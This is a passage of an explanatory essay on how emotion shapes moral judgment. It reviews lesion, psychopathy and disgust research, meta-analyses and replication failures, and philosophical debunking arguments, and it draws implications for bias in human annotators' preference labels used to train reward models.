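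The hippocampus is important for memory and for imagining scenes. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with hippocampal damage approved of sacrifices less often than other people did and had skin responses that indicated more emotional arousal. Together with the VMPFC studies, this suggests that the more emotion people feel, the fewer utilitarian answers they give.

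The amygdala, a region involved in fear and emotional learning, is an exception. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022), five people with damage to one part of it refused sacrifices that healthy people often accept. The researchers draw on the distinction between picturing an action's consequences and consulting a stored value for the action, and conclude that this part of the amygdala is needed for picturing consequences. A region best known for its role in emotion may therefore help people take into account the lives a sacrifice would save.

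### What so few patients can show

Lesion studies can test whether a brain region contributes to moral judgment. If people with damage to the region answer differently, and people with damage elsewhere do not, the region probably contributes to normal answers. Brain scans cannot establish this because they only show that a region is active while people judge, and the activity could be a result of the judgment.

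The size of the contribution is harder to determine. Six patients each answered 13 high-conflict scenarios, and those 78 answers provide much less information than one answer each from 78 people would. The difference from the healthy group only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05 after correction). Iowa researchers took part in the studies by Koenigs, Thomas, Young and Cameron, and some patients may have appeared in more than one of them. The Italian study is therefore better confirmation than another Iowa study would be.

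The damage also impairs too many abilities to isolate the effect of emotion. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) reviewed decades of research on VMPFC patients and listed problems with valuing options, thinking about the future, imagining how events might have gone differently, recognising emotions and remembering accurately. Any of these could affect a patient's answer to the footbridge dilemma. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* argues that the patients have trouble foreseeing the effects of their actions and considering anything beyond what is in front of them, including other people's intentions. On that account, they may feel little about pushing the stranger because they don't properly imagine doing it.

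More widespread damage can change even easy judgments. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, people with this disease, which erodes the front of the brain, gave more utilitarian answers to low-conflict personal dilemmas. Those answers correlated with how the patients processed emotion in faces and with the volume of brain tissue in the VMPFC area. Because the disease has many other effects, this is at best suggestive evidence that even easy cases can depend on emotion.

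### Moral rules and school rules

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes little empathy or guilt, superficial charm, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Clinicians usually diagnose it with a checklist scored out of 40, typically with a threshold of 30. Hervey Cleckley, the psychiatrist who wrote the classic modern description in 1941, compared the condition to colour blindness. He thought his patients could repeat moral words without grasping what they meant.

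In 1995 Robert Blair tested this idea with a task designed for children. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but they won't say the same about hitting. Psychologists call the rule against talking conventional and the rule against hitting moral. Blair reported that psychopathic offenders were more likely to miss this distinction. He attributed this to their lack of empathy, since someone who isn't moved by a victim's pain may not see it as a reason against hitting that holds whatever the teacher says.

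The study can't support the claim that moral understanding depends on emotion, though it became a standard piece of evidence for it. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, the philosopher David Sackris points out that Blair tested only ten psychopathic men, all in one treatment facility, and that only six of them failed to make the distinction. Blair expected men who were indifferent to others' pain to treat hitting like talking in class, but they treated talking in class like hitting. Sackris suggests that they may have wanted to seem especially moral because they were locked up.

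Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) designed a version that made it harder to look good by condemning everything. In their study, 109 offenders had to choose which acts were moral violations and which were not. As Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted, total psychopathy scores were unrelated to performance, though some of the traits that make up psychopathy did predict it. Greene and Young (2020) still describe psychopaths, "or a subset thereof", as failing to draw the distinction.

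According to Sackris, every later attempt to repeat Blair's finding has failed. He lists five, but one used sacrificial dilemmas instead of Blair's task, so the case against the finding is slightly weaker than he suggests. Even so, the finding is based on very few people.

### Knowing without caring

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) gave 21 of Greene's dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. In a stress test, the psychopathic group's levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly, which confirmed that they reacted less than the others. If weak emotion is enough to produce utilitarian answers, the psychopathic offenders should have answered like patients with VMPFC damage. Instead, all three groups approved of impersonal harms more than personal ones, and the differences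 between the groups were not significant.

Cima and colleagues concluded that people can judge such dilemmas normally without normal social emotions, and that emotion matters more for acting on a judgment. Their results don't establish this. The psychopathic group had only 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. That group also had the highest average approval in eight of the 11 dilemmas in which the harm would benefit others, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them.

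The title's claim also goes beyond what the researchers measured. Participants said whether they would carry out an action, not whether it was right. A separate questionnaire asked how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. The groups scored about the same, which is better evidence that the offenders knew the rules. But no test measured whether they cared, which the researchers inferred from the offenders' crimes and diagnoses.

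*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a small correlation (.16) with utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas. At that strength, roughly 55% of people with above-average psychopathy scores would give more utilitarian answers than average, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Psychopathy also correlated at .10 with less mature reasons on tests of moral reasoning, but that correlation was not reliably different from zero (p = .11).

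Even that may be too high, because the average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, although this difference was not quite significant. For personal dilemmas alone, where VMPFC patients stand out, it was only .06. The analysis also counted utilitarian answers as a sign of abnormal moral judgment, so the .16 doesn't establish that the judgments were worse, only that they differed from other people's. *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017), a later study of 191 students, found no consistent link between psychopathy and utilitarian answers.

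Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 25 years of research on people with a clinical diagnosis of psychopathy, excluding the students and members of the public who make up much of the pooled data. According to Sackris, they concluded that diagnosed psychopaths appear "equally capable" of moral judgment. He adds that the diagnosis may group together people who have little in common apart from their offences. If so, a weak average effect could hide real differences between them. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that separate components of psychopathy were associated with opposite answers to sacrificial dilemmas, so the associations could cancel out in a total score.

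More specific questions have produced clearer differences. Young, Koenigs and colleagues gave 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders stories that varied intention and outcome, like the ones the VMPFC patients had judged. The psychopathic offenders were more lenient about accidental harm, perhaps because the victim's suffering affected them less, whereas the VMPFC patients had been more lenient about failed attempts to harm. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. The study asked separately about causing emotional distress and found that psychopathy did affect people's judgments.

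### What emotion adds to moral knowledge

One reading of this research is that people need emotion to know that an action is wrong. Another is that they can know this without much emotion, but need it to weigh conflicting considerations and act on their conclusions.

People with weak emotions mostly pass the easy cases, although the first reading predicts they should fail them. The VMPFC patients refused every low-conflict harm, and Aharoni's offenders could tell moral rules from conventional ones whether their psychopathy scores were high or low. But these adults had had decades to learn the rules. *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, a University of Iowa report, describes people whose VMPFC was damaged before they were 18. They were more willing to approve of harming others for their own benefit, while people injured as adults were not. Emotion may therefore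 matter more for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it, because a child who feels nothing when someone else is hurt has less to learn from.

The second reading fits the high-conflict dilemmas well, and its claim about motivation has some support. *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* linked VMPFC damage to less help for people in distress, although the patients could read other people's intentions about as accurately as the comparison groups. The failed poisoning is harder for this reading to explain, because it involves no conflict between moral rules. The patients who judged that case knew the character meant harm but gave this too little weight.

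Cima and colleagues discuss an idea that would explain both results. Other processes may identify an action as bad, while emotion determines how bad it seems. Suppose a healthy person gives the harm of smothering a baby a weight of 8 and the lives it would save a weight of 5, and so refuses. If brain damage halves the weight of the harm to 4, the person approves. But if the only benefit were escaping the burden of childcare, with a weight of 1, the person would still refuse, because 4 is more than 1. Weakening the emotion therefore changes only the close decisions, which is what Koenigs and colleagues found. It would also make a failed poisoning seem less serious without making it seem innocent.

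The volume-control idea doesn't explain why Cima's own psychopathic participants answered the close cases normally. The researchers suggest that psychopathy may leave intact whichever emotions matter most for these judgments. That is possible, but the idea is hard to test until someone can say in advance which emotions those are.

If the idea is roughly right, annotators who have become emotionally detached will still agree with everyone else when one reply is plainly cruel, but their labels will differ on closer pairs, where the harm in a reply has to be weighed against its usefulness. A check that uses only obvious cases would miss this change. This is an analogy, since annotators are healthy people, but reduced empathy seems to have a similar effect without brain damage. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports this effect in people who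 have difficulty identifying their own feelings.

### When indifference looks like concern

A utilitarian answer can come from indifference to the victim, so researchers have asked whether it is a sign of good moral judgment. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro (2011) found a correlation of .38 between psychopathic traits and utilitarian answers in 208 students. They did not conclude that the students with more of these traits were better at moral reasoning. Marshall, Watts and colleagues explain that Bartels and Pizarro thought such people might choose the utilitarian option for other reasons, including selfish ones.

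Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) turned this into a broader objection. Under utilitarianism, people should give everyone's welfare equal weight, including that of distant strangers, and make sacrifices themselves. In their studies, people who approved of sacrificing others were more tolerant of unethical business conduct, gave less to charity, and were no more likely to think people should help distant strangers. Kahane and colleagues argued that sacrificial dilemmas reveal very little about real concern for the greater good. The link with psychopathy was less consistent. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld list correlations of .29, .22, −.05 and −.33 for Kahane's four samples.

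Paul Conway, Greene and two colleagues replied in 2018 that they call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives. They also ran new studies. Philosophers who described themselves as utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to endorse sacrifices, so the dilemmas have some connection with utilitarian theory. With ordinary participants, Conway and colleagues first reproduced many of Kahane's results by counting answers in the usual way. They then used process dissociation to measure aversion to harm and concern for outcomes separately, and found that antisocial traits went with less aversion to harm but not with more concern for outcomes. Other people gave the same utilitarian answers partly because they wanted to minimise harm.

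Luke and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people. Their model separately estimates a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and general preference for inaction. Process dissociation does not separate that preference from aversion to harm. People with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to norms, but did not differ reliably in their sensitivity to consequences or preference for inaction.

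A single utilitarian answer is therefore poor evidence of concern for others, as Kahane argues, although many people who give one do have that concern, as Conway argues. Thinking style also influences people's answers. Patil and colleagues (2021) found across eight studies that people who were better at reasoning, or more inclined to do it, gave more utilitarian answers, and not because they cared less about harm.

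None of this shows which answer to the footbridge case is correct. An indifferent person may get it right, and a healthy person's horror at pushing may have little to do with the merits of this unusual case. But a correct answer doesn't prove good judgment, because someone who reaches it through indifference will also tend to accept harm when it does less good. Over thousands of preference labels, an indifferent annotator will choose more replies that recommend hurting someone for little benefit, and the reward model will learn from those choices too.

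## Disgust and the severity of moral judgments

Researchers study people with brain damage or psychopathy to see how moral judgment works when feelings are weak. Psychologists also induce a feeling in healthy people, usually disgust, that is unrelated to the case they are judging, and check whether their judgment changes. In early experiments, a bad smell or a bitter drink made people noticeably harsher, but in larger ones the effect shrank almost to nothing. How easily a person feels disgust in general predicts their moral judgments better, though it is harder to say why.

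### Why psychologists chose disgust

Anger is hard to study in this way because people usually get angry when they think somebody has done wrong, and that belief alone could make them judge more harshly. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a man beating up a teenager and then judged unrelated offenders. Their anger led to harsher punishments only if they believed the attacker had escaped justice.

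Rotten food, vomit and insects cause disgust without anyone breaking a moral rule, so a researcher can induce it without also inducing a belief that someone did wrong. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) therefore consider disgust a cleaner test than anger of how emotion affects moral judgment.

Three hypotheses link disgust to moral judgment. The elicitation hypothesis is that wrongdoing makes people feel disgust. The amplification hypothesis is that disgust makes people condemn a wrong act more harshly. The moralisation hypothesis, the most controversial, is that disgust alone can make a harmless act seem wrong. Suppose an annotator reads a chatbot's reply that helps a user cheat an elderly relative. Under the elicitation hypothesis, the reply disgusts the annotator. Under the amplification hypothesis, a bad smell in the office makes the reply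 seem worse than it otherwise would. Under the moralisation hypothesis, the smell could make the annotator object even to a harmless reply about planning a picnic.

Elicitation has fairly good support. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, pooled 78 studies and found that moral violations raised disgust by 0.55 standard deviations. Some of this effect may reflect word choice, since people often say "disgusting" when they mean that something makes them angry. People who receive an unfair offer in the ultimatum game also raise their upper lip as they would at a foul taste, but they may be signalling disapproval on purpose. Even if moral violations do elicit disgust, a person may first reason that an act is wrong and only then feel disgusted. Only the amplification and moralisation hypotheses make disgust a cause of the judgment.

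The usual explanation of how disgust could make moral judgments more severe is affect-as-information, a theory from the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. When people evaluate something, they often consult how they feel, and they don't always notice what caused the feeling. This usually works, because a feeling that arises while someone looks at a thing tends to come from that thing. But a person who feels sick from a smell while reading about a bribe may mistake the sickness for a reaction to the bribe.

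The theory also implies that a feeling should lose its influence once people recognise its real cause. In 1983 Schwarz and Clore reported that people they telephoned on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than those called on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. Later surveys of far more people have found little sign of a weather effect, so the study illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it.

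### Hypnosis, a dirty desk and a bitter drink

Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt published the first experiment of this kind in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained their word, and rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the story contained it. In another story, which involved no wrongdoing, a student representative chose discussion topics that would appeal to both professors and students. Some participants whose word appeared in that story still found fault with him, and one wrote that he seemed to be "up to something". The experiment became the best-known evidence for moralisation.

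Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) tried four other ways to cause disgust. They released a foul-smelling novelty spray, sat people at a filthy desk, asked them to write about a disgusting experience, or showed them a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a man digs through a toilet. The smell made people judge various wrongs more harshly, but the other three methods did so only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations. Affect-as-information can explain this, because people who don't notice a feeling are less likely to mistake it for a reaction to the wrong they are judging. But a pattern that appears in only part of a small sample could easily be due to chance.

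The same researchers had run a pilot study in which people put their arms into a gooey, disgusting substance, and it had no effect on their judgments. They suggested that the substance was too obvious a cause, so participants knew why they felt disgusted and discounted the feeling. The theory predicts this, but one of the largest effects on record came from a very bitter drink, which is just as obvious a cause.

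In 2011 Kendall Eskine and two colleagues gave 57 people a shot of water, sweet berry punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive remedy, and a second drink halfway through the experiment. The participants rated how wrong certain acts were, such as a man cooking and eating his dead dog or a politician condemning corruption while taking bribes. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, put the difference between the bitter and water groups at 1.09 standard deviations. An effect of this size would mean that about 86% of the bitter drinkers judged the acts more harshly than the median water drinker did. Among the 19 conservatives, the effect was 2.21 standard deviations.

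These figures should have raised suspicion because, after exclusions, only 15 people had taken the bitter drink. A sample that small usually misses a modest effect, so the results that reach statistical significance, and therefore tend to get published, are the ones that happened to come out large.

### Larger samples, smaller effects

Landy and Goodwin searched for every experiment, published or unpublished, that had induced disgust unrelated to what was being judged and then measured moral judgment. Across the 50 that tested whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher, it did so by 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). In the earlier comparison, an effect of this size would move the share above the line from 50% to about 54%, rather than to 86%. Disgust accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgments.

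The average effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. Small studies are imprecise, so in a complete record their results should scatter evenly around the average. Too many of the small published studies were on the high side. Landy and Goodwin applied a correction that estimates how many low results are missing, adds made-up results to balance the high ones, and recalculates the average. It added ten studies, and the effect fell to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. The correction involves guesswork, because small studies can find larger effects for other reasons, such as using a stronger smell. But the real unpublished studies also showed almost no effect, so there is reason to doubt the effect even without the correction.

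Even the effect of 0.11 may not all be due to disgust. A person at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put them there, and someone watching *Trainspotting* may disapprove of the drug addict in the toilet scene. In both cases the researcher would have accidentally introduced a belief about wrongdoing, when the aim was to induce disgust without one. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit.

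Schnall and colleagues replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. The title has some support, since the uncorrected average was reliably above zero. Tastes and smells had the largest effect, about 0.37, which fits theories that trace disgust to the rejection of bad food. The original claim was also that disgust sways some people more than others, but the meta-analysis couldn't test this because too few studies had measured such differences. Landy and Goodwin responded in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

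Larger experiments have since tested the most promising exceptions. In *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (2016), Johnson, Wortman and colleagues studied two samples totaling 1,412 people. Inducing disgust did not make participants' moral judgments more severe, even among those who were sensitive to their bodily states.

Ghelfi and colleagues then combined 11 replications of the bitter drink experiment, with 1,137 people in total. People rated the bitter drink 5.8 out of 7 for disgust and water only 1.4. But on a 100-point scale of wrongness, the bitter group's ratings averaged 70.7, the water group's 68.9 and the sweet group's 71.3. The gap between bitter and water is about a tenth of a standard deviation, so an effect as small as Landy and Goodwin's 0.11 remains possible. However, disgust is a poor explanation even for that gap, because the sweet group, who drank a pleasant fruit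 punch, judged at least as harshly. The replications also didn't clearly reproduce the special sensitivity of conservatives, although that analysis included only 142 conservatives.

A related finding also failed to replicate. Schnall and two other colleagues had reported that people who washed their hands after a disgusting film clip judged wrongs less harshly, as if washing had removed the feeling. In *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated the study with enough people to have a 99% chance of detecting the effect, and found no difference.

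The evidence for moralisation is weaker. In the 13 experiments Landy and Goodwin found on acts that aren't normally moral matters, disgust made people's judgments harsher by 0.21 standard deviations. It would be strange if disgust changed judgments of harmless acts more than judgments of wrong ones, and the effect was again smaller in unpublished studies (0.14) than in published ones (0.33). A later, more direct test, *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions*, found no such effect.

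Some failed replications don't count against the theory. Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023), in *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, asked 498 people in Japan to write about either a disgusting experience or an ordinary day at home. An earlier Japanese study had found an effect of 0.88 with this method, whereas their effects ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. But the people who wrote about disgusting experiences did not report more disgust afterwards than the others. The study shows that typing up a memory is a weak way to disgust someone online, so it provides little evidence about what happens when people are disgusted.

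Other unpleasant sensations may affect moral judgments as much as disgust does. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), 77 students rated offences while holding one gloved hand in imitation vomit, ice water or lukewarm water. For moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend, ratings averaged 4.08 out of 7 in ice water, 3.62 in vomit and 3.42 in lukewarm water. Only the difference between ice water and lukewarm water was reliable. The ice water caused more discomfort than the vomit caused disgust, so the strength of a feeling may matter more than its kind. This is one small study, but annotators are more likely to be bothered by a cold office or an aching back than by a foul smell.

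Salvo and colleagues pooled 101 studies and reached a much more favourable conclusion, estimating an amplification effect of 0.40, or 0.30 when they counted only passing disgust. They found no clear sign of publication bias, but they included only published, peer-reviewed papers in English, and Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect in unpublished studies. Their list also omits the repeats of the bitter drink experiment and the study of 1,412 people. The results they pooled varied enormously, and one of their comparisons suggests that the effect depends on whom the disgust is directed at. When people felt disgust towards someone else and judged someone else, the effect was 0.68. When the disgust was not directed at anybody, which is closer to the case of an annotator with an upset stomach, the effect was −0.03, though only eight studies tested this.

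The largest and most careful tests of disgust unrelated to the act being judged have found effects close to zero, and they would probably have detected a large effect. The debate continues, though, as Landy's own primer, *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), shows.

### People who are easily disgusted

People differ in how much disgust they feel at things like mould on leftovers or a stranger's sweat. Psychologists measure this trait, disgust sensitivity, by asking people how they would react to such things. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of .23 between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation. With a correlation of that size, about 57% of people with above-average disgust sensitivity would also judge more harshly than average, compared with 50% if the two were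 unrelated. The link was stronger for some kinds of disgust, such as sexual disgust, and for some kinds of moral question.

In the same units, Landy and Goodwin's effect of induced disgust is only .06. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against treating the trait as a long-lasting version of the feeling, because researchers have very little evidence that the two affect moral judgment in comparable ways. Easily disgusted people may judge harshly for some reason other than frequent disgust. Experimenters can randomly assign people to smell something foul, but they can't randomly assign how easily disgusted people are.

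The causation could also run the other way. Landy and Goodwin point out that people often encounter disgusting things because someone has broken a rule, for example by not washing or by leaving a dog's mess on the pavement. A person who is strict about rules will notice and mind such things more, and so may score high on disgust sensitivity because of their moral views. Politics might also explain part of the correlation, since political conservatives tend to be more sensitive to disgust and, at least in some conditions, more inclined to punish.

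Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, questioned whether the link has much to do with disgust in particular. They asked 202 Americans how strongly seven unpleasant situations would make them feel each of ten things, including disgust, anger, anxiety and alertness. The same people then rated how wrong it was to commit ordinary moral offences, break school rules, or do things that were merely unwise, such as eating junk food or running in the rain. The table shows some of the correlations between the two sets of ratings.

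| Tendency to feel | Moral offences | Broken school rules | Unwise acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusted | .30 | .32 | .31 |
| Irritated | .18 | .26 | .36 |
| Angry | .05 | .31 | .41 |
| Afraid | −.07 | .28 | .32 |
| Calm | −.13 | .03 | −.01 |

Sensitivity to disgust predicted judgments about moral offences and junk food equally well. If disgust had a special moral function, it should have predicted the moral judgments better. People who were more sensitive to other feelings also judged more harshly, and anger predicted judgments of unwise acts better than disgust did. In further studies, people who were more sensitive to disgust also gave more extreme ratings of other people's competence and of how things looked. Landy and Piazza explain this with affect-as-information, the idea that people use their feelings as information when they evaluate something. On this account, people with stronger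 feelings of any kind make more extreme judgments.

Disgust had the strongest link with harsh judgments of ordinary moral offences, and fear and anger had almost none, so the feelings are not interchangeable. The results for calmness count against the possibility that some people simply choose high numbers on every scale. Those people would also have said they would feel very calm, so calmness would have correlated with harshness too.

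### The dispute over trusting disgust

Whether disgust deserves any authority in moral judgments is a separate question from how much it influences them. In "The Wisdom of Repugnance", a 1997 essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued that repugnance sometimes expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he asked whether anyone can give a fully adequate reason for the horror of incest between father and daughter, even with consent, or of eating human flesh. If nobody can, and the horror is still justified, then being unable to explain a revulsion doesn't discredit it.

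The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust is about contamination, not harm. In her view it expresses a wish not to be an animal that decays and dies, and people manage that wish by projecting the qualities they fear onto others. Societies have described Jews, women, gay men and lower castes as dirty or slimy to keep them down. She contrasts disgust with indignation, which at least involves a claim about harm that other people can examine. The philosopher Daniel Kelly reached a similar conclusion in *Yuck!* (2011) by considering how disgust evolved. It protected people from poison and disease, and for that purpose a false alarm is much less harmful than a missed danger. When people began to apply disgust to social rules and outsiders, it remained prone to false alarms. Kelly concludes that people's disgust at something is no evidence that it is wrong.

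*People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (Laurent and Li, 2024) provides a mild example of what worries Nussbaum. People read about a man who shoplifted or masturbated in a shop's toilet cubicle. They rated his character as more immoral if he also liked to snack on dead skin from his feet (4.6 out of 7) than if he snacked on chips (3.7). However, they did not rate the offence itself as significantly worse or recommend significantly more punishment.

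Alexandra Plakias partly defended disgust in "The Good and the Bad of Disgust" (2013). She argues that some wrongs spread through a group, because people who see others cheat or bully without consequences may start to do it themselves. Disgust can be a fitting response to such conduct because it makes people keep their distance. Disgust at a harmless minority would still be a mistake, just as fear of a harmless spider is. On her account, people have to assess each case of disgust, whereas Kelly would disregard them all.

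The experiments with smells and drinks only partly settle this dispute. Kass was defending repugnance at the act itself, which is integral affect, and he could agree that a foul smell is no evidence about cloning. The experiments do weaken the fear that unrelated disgust routinely corrupts moral judgment, but they also weaken the idea that disgust is what makes people condemn things in the first place.

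Studies of integral disgust are more relevant, and they suggest that it often explains little about moral judgments that beliefs about harm don't. Edward Royzman and colleagues gave people dilemmas in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. People's beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted their verdicts better than the balance of their disgust and sympathy did. In another study, people judged a dinner guest who spat into a napkin. Their beliefs about whether anyone had suffered for it predicted their judgments better than their disgust did. This conflicts with Haidt's finding that discomfort at watching an offensive act predicted condemnation better than perceived harm did. The findings may be reconcilable if people who feel uncomfortable also suspect a harm that the story denies.

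Another approach is to reduce disgust and see whether moral judgments change. *Moral offense or stomachache*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes experiments in which people took ginger, which settles the stomach. The ginger softened only their judgments of violations of one's own bodily purity, such as contact with corpses or faeces. Physical disgust may therefore influence a narrow set of judgments, where it is also most likely to reflect a risk of disease. The boundary of that set is uncertain, because Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, found about nine different meanings of "purity" in the research.

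Passing disgust, such as from a bad smell, seems to be a small source of error in annotators' preference labels. The experiments asked for ratings of single acts, and preference labels should be even less sensitive because they only compare two replies. A bad smell matters only if it makes the faults in one reply seem worse than those in the other. Even then, its effect should mostly average out unless many annotators share it.

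Stable differences between people are a larger concern. With a correlation of .23, a group of annotators one standard deviation above average in disgust sensitivity would judge about 0.23 standard deviations more harshly than average, twice the effect that Landy and Goodwin found for induced disgust. Collecting more labels from the same group would not reduce this difference. The difference would be signal to a developer who wanted to know what these annotators value, but it might be bias to one who wanted to know which replies do harm. The correlation also does not show which group is mistaken, since people who are hard to disgust could be too lenient.

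## When a feeling is evidence, and of what

Knowing that a feeling influenced a judgment doesn't settle whether the judgment is right. Some philosophers argue that certain moral feelings respond to things that don't matter morally, and so deserve little trust. Others think that without feelings, people would never notice that anything mattered. Comparing how often people have a particular feeling about wrong acts with how often they have it about acceptable ones can make the dispute easier to resolve. Annotators' judgments add a further complication, because a developer may want them for some purpose other than evidence.

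### Explaining a judgment away

A debunking argument gives a reason to distrust a judgment by describing the process that produced it, without first showing that the judgment is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* likens this to discovering that a scientific instrument is faulty.

In the best-known example, Peter Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) offers an evolutionary explanation of why most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the stranger off the footbridge. For most of human history, people could only kill each other at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved an immediate emotional response to that sort of violence. Diverting a train is too recent a way of killing for people to have evolved such a response to it. Singer, a utilitarian, argues that it makes no moral difference that one way of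 killing is a million years old and the other only two hundred, and concludes that people should push the stranger.

Greene has made a similar argument. The philosopher Selim Berker rejects it, but first sets out what he considers its best version. In outline, the argument that Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, attributes to Singer and Greene runs as follows:

1. The emotional process behind refusals like the footbridge one responds to whether a harm is "personal", which roughly means close and physical.
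2. Whether a harm is personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this process responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So these refusals have no real authority, whereas the intuition that favours saving more people keeps its authority.

Greene answered in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he labelled a work in progress. He accepts this as a fair summary, but would say only that the refusals are less reliable. He also has better evidence for the first step than the brain scans. In a 2009 experiment, he and his colleagues asked separate groups about four ways of getting the man off the footbridge. Pushing him by hand was acceptable to 31%, and pushing him with a pole to 33%. Approval rose to 59% if he fell through a trapdoor opened by a nearby switch, and to 63% if the switch was further away. Approval therefore depended on "personal force",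 or roughly whether someone's own muscles did the pushing, while touch and distance made little difference.

If personal force is irrelevant, people's answers are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which answer is wrong. Singer would treat the footbridge like the switch. Someone else could agree that personal force is irrelevant and decide that opening the trapdoor is as bad as pushing. In 2008, Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose articles helped make these cases famous, concluded for separate reasons that a bystander may not even divert the trolley.

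### What discredits a judgment

Berker also considers some worse arguments that people often use against emotional judgments. The crudest is that an intuition is suspect because an emotion caused it. This assumes what it should prove, since a long philosophical tradition treats emotions as a way of finding out what matters. A better argument is that emotional shortcuts are unreliable elsewhere, so they are probably unreliable in ethics too. But psychologists can call a shortcut in probability unreliable because they know the right answers, and people disagree about the right answers in ethics. Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology A Heuristic?*, faces the same difficulty when he suggests that deontological thinking is a rule of thumb that usually works but sometimes misfires. Appealing to evolution doesn't discredit emotional intuitions in particular, because evolution presumably also shaped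 the intuition that five deaths are worse than one. Singer calls that a rational intuition with no evolutionary origin, which Berker finds hard to believe.

His main objection is that the brain research adds nothing to even the best version of the argument. The argument is just as strong without the word "emotional" in its first step. Its force comes from the second step, the claim that personal harm is morally irrelevant, which no experiment can establish. Critics of utilitarianism can likewise reply that the urge to save the greater number fails to reflect something relevant, such as the fact that the five are separate people whose interests can't be added up. The two sides would then be back to arguing about what matters morally.

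Greene agrees with Singer that science alone can't establish a moral conclusion, and according to Roskies (2018), all parties to the dispute accept this. But Greene thinks science can still help us reach one. For example, research shows that the defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death penalty cases. This makes the decisions unfair only if race ought to be irrelevant, which is a moral claim. Hardly anyone disputes that claim, but without the research nobody could be sure that race was influencing juries. Greene thinks it is almost as uncontroversial that personal force ought to be irrelevant.

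Greene is right that the research contributes something, but his example also supports the part of Berker's objection that matters most for preference labels. A juror who calmly reasoned towards a harsher verdict because of the defendant's race would be just as unfair as an angry one. A judgment is discredited when the wrong things influence it. Emotion is at most a clue that this has happened, and Greene himself describes the connection as probabilistic.

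### Unfamiliar problems

Greene thinks the clue is most useful when a problem is new. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), a summary of a talk, he compares gut reactions to a camera's automatic settings and conscious reasoning to its manual mode, and says that good moral judgment needs both. In a 2014 article with the same title, he argues that people should rely less on gut reactions to unfamiliar problems, meaning those that evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared them for, because they could get such problems right by instinct only through luck.

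Feelings that people learn from experience have the same limit. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, says that to have a good intuition, a person must have learned from similar cases, with feedback that matched the values they want to serve. Greene suspects that poor feedback is the main problem in public controversies, because each group rewards its members for feeling as the group does. An annotator's anger at a reply about abortion could come from years of consistent experience and still reflect only which side they grew up on.

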